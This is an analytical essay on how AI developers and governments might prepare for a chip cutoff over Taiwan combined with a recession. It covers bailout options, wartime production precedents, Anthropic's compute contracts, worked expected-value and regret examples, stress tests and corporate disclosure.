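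Officials could also arrange a merger, as they did in March 2008 when JPMorgan bought the failing bank Bear Stearns with about $29 billion of support from the Federal Reserve. Based on the end-2025 figures, a merged OpenAI and Anthropic would have had 2.7 million H100-equivalents, enough for larger training runs than either could do alone. But the merger would leave one fewer developer to test different ideas or find mistakes in another's work. Renting chips from a struggling rival, as Anthropic did, brings much of the same benefit without a merger.

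The Defense Production Act (DPA) allows loans, guarantees and purchase commitments, but its budget is small by AI standards. The fund can carry over only $750 million of uncommitted money from one year to the next, which would cover OpenAI's 2026 cash burn for about six days. Purchases and subsidies above $50 million for a single shortfall normally need an act of Congress. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) describes an October 2026 plan closer to the usual scale, with up to $150 million for oil refineries. The Pentagon has requested $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027, mainly for things like chemicals, minerals and munitions, according to the Congressional Research Service. A large rescue of AI companies would almost certainly need new money from Congress. Since 2010, the Federal Reserve has been able to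 run emergency programs only for a broad group of borrowers, not for one failing company.

### Should taxpayers stand behind AI companies?

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said a federal "backstop" could help finance new data centers, according to Tom's Hardware. The company withdrew the idea almost immediately. Friar wrote that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", and chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025)). OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories, which Altman treated as a separate matter.

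David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a rescue. He argued, as quoted in The Blaze, that the United States has at least five major developers and that others would replace any that failed. Officials confirmed that they were not considering a backstop (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025)). Elizabeth Warren still asked, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, for assurances that taxpayers would not prop up OpenAI at the expense of working people.

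The main economic objection is that a promise of rescue encourages bad investments. Suppose a data center has an even chance of gaining $10 billion or losing $12 billion. On average it loses $1 billion, so nobody should build it. If the government covers half of any loss, the owner builds it because they now gain $2 billion on average, while taxpayers lose an average of $3 billion.

The case for a backstop is that the failure of a large developer would hurt people who had no part in its decisions. Chipmakers would lose orders, and lenders might refuse credit even to sound companies. If American developers stopped buying chips for two years while China's state banks kept lending, the United States could also lose some of its lead in AI.

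Sacks's argument works well when one company fails because of its own mistakes, but it is much weaker in a global recession, when the other four developers may also be short of money. Data centers can keep running after their owners go bankrupt, so the government could protect the computing power without protecting the shareholders. In 2009, General Motors went through bankruptcy in about 40 days with government financing. Its factories kept operating, and its old shareholders lost nearly everything. Financing a bankruptcy this way seems better than announcing a guarantee in advance.

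A government's promise never to rescue anyone is hard to believe. The US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail on September 15, 2008, and rescued AIG the next day. In an interview quoted by Common Dreams, Altman said he expected the government to end up as AI's "insurer of last resort". Lenders who agree with him may already be charging AI companies too little interest.

### What wartime production can teach

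American officials began the Second World War by giving orders priority ratings, but this soon proved inadequate. In the first half of 1942, military buyers placed more than $100 billion of orders, about as much as the whole economy had produced in 1940. So many orders had a high priority that factories could no longer use the ratings to decide what to make first.

The Controlled Materials Plan, which took effect in 1943, replaced the queue for metal with a budget. Every quarter, the War Production Board estimated the supply of steel, copper and aluminum and divided it among the Army, the Navy and other agencies. Each agency divided its share among its contractors, who passed portions on to their suppliers, so the total promised could not exceed the estimated supply. Supply was also growing, and aluminum output rose more than fivefold between 1939 and 1943.

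Compute would be easier to ration than metal in one way, because officials could quickly correct their mistakes. Aluminum built into a bomber is used up, but a chip used for a military job this week can run a hospital's software next week. However, computing power is less interchangeable than metal, so officials would have to ration it by chip type and site.

America's wartime synthetic rubber program is a more tempting comparison. Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off about 90% of America's natural rubber supply. The government rationed tires and gasoline, persuaded rival companies to share patents, and paid about $700 million for 51 plants. Production of general-purpose synthetic rubber rose from 231 tons in all of 1941 to around 70,000 tons a month in 1945.

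That spending equaled about 0.4% of one year's national output, and the same share today would be more than $100 billion. TSMC has already promised $265 billion for Arizona, so money is not the obstacle to a similar success with chips. In 1942, oil and rubber companies already understood the chemistry, and ordinary industrial suppliers could build most of the equipment. A new chip plant, however, needs ASML's machines and experienced staff, and more money would not produce either quickly.

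Wartime research may be a better guide for AI developers. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran much of the US military's research in World War II. The office spent about half a billion dollars through more than 2,200 contracts with universities and companies. More than a fifth of the money went to MIT, mainly for radar. Gross and Sampat found that places that produced more of the office's inventions went on to patent more until at least the 1970s.

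The office mostly paid contractors' costs and let scientists decide how to solve a problem, which suits research with unpredictable results. A radar laboratory could use the money to buy new equipment, but during a chip shortage a grant would only help one AI laboratory outbid another. The government would therefore have to award time on chips instead of cash.

### Countries with few chips

Countries other than the United States and China have only about 18% of the world's AI compute, and American companies own some of that. Countries with few chips depend on others to sell them hardware, rent them computing power or let them use a finished model.

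Recent emergencies suggest that governments would only partly keep their promises of access. In April 2020 the White House asked the American company 3M to stop exporting medical masks to Canada and Latin America. It relented within days, after 3M agreed to import more masks from its Asian factories. In March 2021 Italy blocked the export of 250,000 vaccine doses to Australia, and India held back vaccine exports for months. Even friendly governments put their own voters first, though they sometimes let partners have a smaller share.

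American chip policy has also changed quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped exports of computing power to most countries, and the Trump administration soon withdrew the caps. In May 2025 it announced a deal that would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) argues for keeping the most powerful data centers in the United States and its closest allies while supplying less powerful systems to other partners. She also reports that even close allies have called for computing power from outside the United States. Under her approach, partners would have useful access in normal times but probably a weaker claim on leading chips in a shortage.

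A government can cut off access to models faster than it can stop shipments. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted the controls 18 days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*. A hospital abroad that relied on one of these models might have had little time to switch. A model with downloadable weights would be safer in this respect, because no foreign government can withdraw a copy already running on local chips.

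Small promises of chips would be the easiest to keep. Reserving 10,000 H100-equivalents for each of 50 countries would take 500,000, or about 3% of the stock at the end of 2025. That could keep basic services running without slowing American developers much. A promise of enough chips to train a frontier model would probably fail because it would compete with those developers for supply.

Countries that supply something essential for making accelerators could ask for finished ones in return. South Korea could do this with memory, and the Netherlands with lithography machines. A country that only hosts American data centers has less leverage. It could seize the servers, but the owner could lock them remotely and refuse to send spare parts.

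## How can a developer or a government prepare for both at once?

A developer that fears a chip shortage has reason to commit money years ahead to secure compute, but the risk of a recession is a reason to avoid such commitments. A war over Taiwan would probably bring both a shortage and a recession, so a plan for only one of them could fail.

### How protection against one crisis can worsen the other

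In a long compute contract, a developer agrees to pay a cloud company a minimum amount over several years. The developer keeps its old price if chips become scarce, while its rivals pay far more. But if its customers leave, it still owes the minimum and could go bankrupt.

Nvidia has already lost money on commitments of this kind. It designed its H20 chip to comply with American export rules on China and ordered supplies to make it. In 2025 the US government began requiring a license to sell the chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase obligations, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Nvidia earned $43 billion in the last quarter of that fiscal year, so it could easily absorb the charge, but a small data center company that had ordered too much could not absorb a loss that large.

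Backup chip factories have the same problem if their owners borrow to build them. Suppose a plant owes $1 billion a year in interest. At full capacity it sells $6 billion of chips a year, with $2.5 billion of fixed costs and $1 billion of costs that vary with output, so it earns $1.5 billion after interest. If a recession cuts orders by 40%, sales fall to $3.6 billion but costs before interest fall only to $3.1 billion, so the plant loses $500 million after interest. It might then close and be unavailable in a later war. If its owners had sold shares instead of borrowing, it would still earn $500 million.

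Avoiding long commitments also costs money. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the second. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company mainly blamed a $2 billion non-cash charge for donations and $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. Assuming a 30% premium, Anthropic paid about $1.15 billion extra for that compute, about twice its operating loss, even though TSMC's factories were running normally that year.

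### What Anthropic has promised to pay

By November 10, 2026, Anthropic had promised to pay $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and another $381 billion by the end of 2030. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) examined $630 billion of the contracts and found that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of them by value.

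The table gives the terms of four contracts. The first three rows come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the SpaceX row comes from the investment firm InterCapital.

| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only a serious breach that Amazon does not fix |
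| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | A breach by Microsoft, or capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceX (original contract) | $1.25 billion a month | To May 2029 | Either side can leave with 90 days' notice |

These contracts protect Anthropic's access to chips already running much better than its access to chips TSMC has yet to make. If a blockade kept new servers from reaching Microsoft, Anthropic could cancel the missing capacity and save the money, but it would still lack the compute. Its suppliers also need chips for their own AI products, and Anthropic has warned that they could put their own needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

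The SpaceX contract is easier for either side to leave, which helps Anthropic in a recession but puts its supply of chips at risk in a shortage. If demand fell, Anthropic could give notice and owe only three more months of rent, or $3.75 billion. If rents tripled, SpaceX could give notice and use the chips itself or rent them to someone else. PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency move to other data centers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, assuming they had capacity available.

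Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little notice, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, equal to 15% of what Anthropic must pay over the 12 months from October. Anthropic now offers discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which passes some of the risk to them.

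By a rough calculation, Anthropic's cash and short-term investments would last about 20 months if a severe recession halved its revenue and it stayed there, or about 29 months if the company also received all $81 billion from its share sale. It held $131.9 billion at the end of September. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, and its costs other than compute and the donation charge were equivalent to about $23 billion. With half that revenue, it would be short by about $60 billion in the first year, and by more after that because its compute payments rise.

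Anthropic could stretch this by renting out spare compute or cutting other costs. A halving of revenue is also a harsh assumption for a company whose sales grew by 47% in a single quarter. But the calculation is less reassuring than a comparison of its cash with its recent losses, because most of its committed spending has not started yet.

### Eight measures in four situations

| Measure | Calm | Chip cutoff | Recession | Both |
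|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long compute contracts | Cheaper than short rentals | Hold the price of chips already running | Bills stay the same while income falls | Useful while the buyer can pay |
| Chip reserves | Lose about a third of their value each year | Cover the first months | Tie up cash | Useful, but hard to finance |
| Cash and low debt | Slower growth than rivals | Can outbid others for existing chips | The best protection | Buys time |
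| Early share sales | Dilute the owners | Same as cash | Bring in money before the market closes | Same as cash |
| Data centers in several regions | Extra cost | Add no chips | Extra fixed cost | Help if the war damages data centers |
| Several chip designs | Extra engineering, but more bargaining power | Little help if TSMC makes them all | Let a developer use the cheapest | Little help with supply |
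| More efficient models | Lower cost per user | More work from the same chips | Smaller bills, unless a contract fixes them | Help with both problems |
| Openly downloadable models | Often less capable | Can run on any suitable chips still available | Survive the failure of their developer | Keep basic services running |

Using several chip designs protects a developer against trouble at one designer or cloud company. Anthropic spent years building software that assigns its work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia or AMD, which also helps it hold down costs. But TSMC makes nearly all of these chips.

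More efficient models come closest to helping in both crises. A developer that can serve the same users with half the chips can survive a smaller chip supply and a smaller budget. However, a developer with a fixed contract can't reduce its bill this way, and in good years developers tend to use the savings for bigger models and more users. To have any spare capacity in a crisis, a developer would need to know beforehand which services it could move to a smaller model and how quickly.

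Holding cash is expensive because the company could have spent it on growth, but cash is much cheaper to raise early than after a crash. If a company worth $1 trillion sells $50 billion of new shares, its existing owners give up just under 5% of it. If they wait until a crash cuts its value by two-thirds, they give up 13% to raise the same sum. Anthropic raised money early, even before its listing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

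Openly downloadable models mostly protect users. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) recounts that Anthropic suspended access to the two affected models even for American customers during the June 2026 export controls. A downloaded model would have kept running. The best open models still trail the leading closed ones by some months, although Nvidia, which sells chips to the people who run open models, writes in its *2026 Annual Report* that they "have reached the frontier". Even with that lag, an open model is often good enough as a fallback.

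### An illustrative choice for a developer with $20 billion

Suppose a developer starts the year with $20 billion. It expects $30 billion of revenue and $10 billion of costs other than compute, and it needs a fixed amount of compute for its research and services. It can buy that compute for the year with a $15 billion fixed contract or with short rentals, which would also total $15 billion in calm conditions.

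In a chip cutoff, rental prices triple, so the short rentals cost $45 billion. In a recession, revenue halves and rental prices fall by 60%, so the short rentals cost $6 billion. The example assumes that the two price changes multiply if both happen, so rental prices end up 20% above normal and the short rentals cost $18 billion. The table shows the money left after a year, in billions of dollars.

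| Choice | Calm | Chip cutoff | Recession | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed contract | 25 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Short rentals | 25 | −5 | 19 | 7 |
| Three-quarters contract, one-quarter rentals | 25 | 17.5 | 12.3 | 9.3 |

A developer with only short rentals would have to borrow $5 billion (the −5) or run fewer chips. If it spent just $15 billion on rentals, it would have a third of the compute and could lose most of its customers.

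To choose by expected value, the developer multiplies each result by its probability and adds up the products. Suppose the chances are 80% for calm, 3% for a cutoff alone, 15% for a recession alone and 2% for both. The fixed contract then leaves $22.45 billion on average and short rentals leave $22.84 billion, so short rentals are the better choice. But if the chance of a cutoff alone is 5% and calm is 78%, the contract is better. The choice changes when the chance of a cutoff alone reaches about 4.3%, and nobody can estimate the chance of a war that precisely.

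Regret here is the gap between a choice's result and the result of the better of the two pure choices in the same situation. The fixed contract's largest regret is $9 billion, in a recession, and the short rentals' is $30 billion, in a cutoff. The mixture's largest regret is $7.5 billion. A developer that wants to minimize its largest regret would put about 77% of its compute under contract, which lowers the figure to $6.9 billion.

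Choosing by smallest regret works without probabilities, but it therefore gives a remote danger as much weight as a likely one. Adding an option that nobody would pick can also change the ranking of the others. The method seems most useful here as a check on expected value. The contract and the rentals differ by less than $400 million on average but by many billions in their worst outcomes, so a developer would give up little expected value to avoid the worst one.

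The example's weakest assumption is that lower demand would bring rents back to nearly normal if both crises happened. Rents might instead stay at three times their normal level if governments and rich rivals took every available chip. A developer with only short rentals would then be $20 billion short in a combined crisis, and the fixed contract would also be better on average.

### Testing a plan without knowing the odds

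A stress test checks whether a company would survive one severe case, without estimating how likely that case is. In 2009 the Federal Reserve tested the 19 largest American banks against a deeper recession than forecasters expected. It found that ten of them together needed about $75 billion more capital, and it required them to raise it.

In the example, a suitable stress test would be two years of cutoff and recession together. The developer would end with no cash under the fixed contract, $1.5 billion short of cash under the mixture and $6 billion short under short rentals. No option leaves any cash to spare, so the developer needs more whichever it picks. Under the mixture, raising an extra $5 billion by selling shares would let it survive for about 28 months instead of 22.

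Robust decision-making starts with a plan and searches for the conditions that would make it fail. Lempert, Popper and Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, set out the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts simulate the plan under thousands of combinations of assumptions, identify what the failures have in common, revise the plan and test it again. RAND researchers later used the method with a water agency in Southern California and found that its plan failed mainly when rainfall declined, less water reached the aquifers and climate change also reduced imported supplies.

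In a small version of the search, the mixture survives a two-year cutoff even if rents rise fivefold, as long as the cloud company honors the contract. But if revenue halves, the developer runs out of money after about two years and seven months, even with cheap rentals. A long recession is therefore the bigger threat to this plan. The developer could look for a contract that lets it drop some capacity when its revenue falls, even if it costs more in normal years.

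A scenario exercise tests the people who would carry out the plan. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell had managers work through possible futures, including one with a sharp rise in oil prices. Pierre Wack, who led the work, wrote in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985) that the exercise helped Shell respond to the 1973 oil shock, though he was judging his own project.

An AI developer's exercise could begin with a quarantine of Taiwan in week 1 and have lenders refuse new loans in week 3. The finance chief might try to cancel contracts while the head of computing tried to sign more. It is better to discover that disagreement before a real crisis. Like the CSIS war games, such an exercise cannot be used to estimate how likely the events are.

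### Warning signs that trigger action

American chip buyers received classified warnings about Taiwan in 2021 and 2023 and placed no significant new orders. A company is more likely to act on a warning if its managers have agreed beforehand what they will do when a particular sign appears. Britain's plan for Thames flood defenses works roughly this way. Officials track ten indicators, including sea level, and can bring construction forward if the water rises faster than expected.

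The thresholds below are examples, which a developer would have to adjust to its own contracts and finances.

| Sign | Possible crisis | First step |
|---|---|---|
| War-risk premiums for ships to Taiwan triple | Chip cutoff | Fly finished chips out and stop retiring old ones |
| China orders ships bound for Taiwan to stop for inspection | Chip cutoff | Prepare to suspend the least important services |
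| The rent for an H100 falls by 30% in a quarter | Recession | Sign no new long contracts |
| Interest rates on data center companies' bonds rise by 3 percentage points | Recession | Sell shares or borrow while lenders are still willing |

Most alarms would probably be false. Suppose a sign appears before 80% of crises but also in 10% of years without one, and the chance of a crisis is 4% a year. Over 1,000 years, the sign would appear in 32 of the 40 years with a crisis and 96 of the 960 years without one, so one alarm in four would be real. The first steps should therefore be cheap and easy to reverse, such as keeping old chips for another few months rather than buying a year's supply.

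The steps also have to be quick enough to finish after the warning signs appear. A listed company can sell more shares within days if markets are open, but changing foundries takes about five years, and no sign of an approaching blockade would come that early. If signs of a cutoff and a recession appear together, the developer might want to sign long contracts because of the cutoff and avoid them because of the recession. Raising cash first helps with both the cutoff and the recession.

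### What a government can add

A government can take on some of the risk that a developer cannot, because it can usually borrow in a recession. It could agree to pay for a fifth of the developer's $15 billion contract, or $3 billion a year, whenever a recession halved the developer's revenue, and use that share of the compute for public research. Under the fixed contract, the developer's money would then last nearly three years instead of two. In return, the government could claim a fifth of the chips for hospitals or defense during a cutoff without using emergency powers.

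In a combined crisis, the government would both pay for the chips and use them, so neither side would have to choose which part of the agreement applied. The main difficulty is setting the terms in a boom, when a developer that expects demand to keep growing sees little value in the government's help. But a government that waits for a recession would get a weaker promise of chips.

A government can also build up public compute when other buyers cut back. Its orders would keep factories open, and it would have more chips if a war followed. It should use the chips rather than store them, since they lose value quickly.

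If the United States funded backup plants through grants or by buying shares, the plants would be less exposed to a recession than if it funded them with loans. China has less need to prepare its plants for a recession, because its state banks can keep lending through one. Taiwan should buy its reserve fuel before a crisis raises the price. A small country that only buys chips could sign contracts for compute already running nearby and keep a tested open model ready, which would cost far less than building a factory.

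### What companies disclose about their plans

Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, on October 26 and amended it in November. According to Zhou, Anthropic warns investors in the prospectus that a conflict, blockade or economic coercion around Taiwan could severely disrupt the supply of advanced chips for years. Chen (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center* that the company also describes its reliance on a few makers of processors and memory, mainly in East Asia.

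Companies write risk warnings like these largely to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors, so the warnings are not plans. The accounts of Anthropic's prospectus describe its several chip designs and its cash, but none describes what the company would do if deliveries stopped. They don't cover how long it could keep training models, which customers it would serve first or whether it has chips in reserve. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* also wanted to know how much of Anthropic's capacity for 2027 and 2028 was under construction, and what would happen to its finances if projects were late.

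Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic has to order compute years before it knows its revenue, and that it plans around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat nine times out of ten. This is a sensible test for a recession, though a severe one could easily push growth below that level. It doesn't test for a cutoff, and ordering cautiously makes a developer more likely to run short of compute if demand is strong. That may be partly why Anthropic had to rent so much expensive short-term compute in 2026.

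Nvidia's disclosures suggest it has become more exposed to a recession. Hudson Labs, a financial research firm, reports that Nvidia now agrees to buy cloud capacity that its partners can't sell. Nvidia's debt also rose from $8.5 billion in January 2026 to $33.4 billion in July, and its investments in private companies and infrastructure financiers reached $99 billion. In a slump, it could lose chip sales, have to pay for unused data centers and see those investments fall in value, all in the same year. TSMC took a much smaller risk of this kind when it bought about $500 million of Anthropic's shares at the listing price, according to Webindia123's *TSMC invests USD 500 million in Anthropic, acquires 0.03% stake* (2026).

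Nvidia also discloses that one AI research company accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting compute from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) concludes that this is very likely OpenAI, which rents nearly all its compute, reportedly mostly on long contracts. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders can't check how much of that spending it could cancel, and it is hard to judge how far a crisis at OpenAI would spread to its suppliers.

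Companies have good reason to keep some details private, since rivals could exploit them and an enemy could use them to choose targets. They could still give a regulator the results of a common stress test, as banks do. The regulator could ask each large developer how many months it could keep operating with half its revenue and no new chips, and which services it would stop first.
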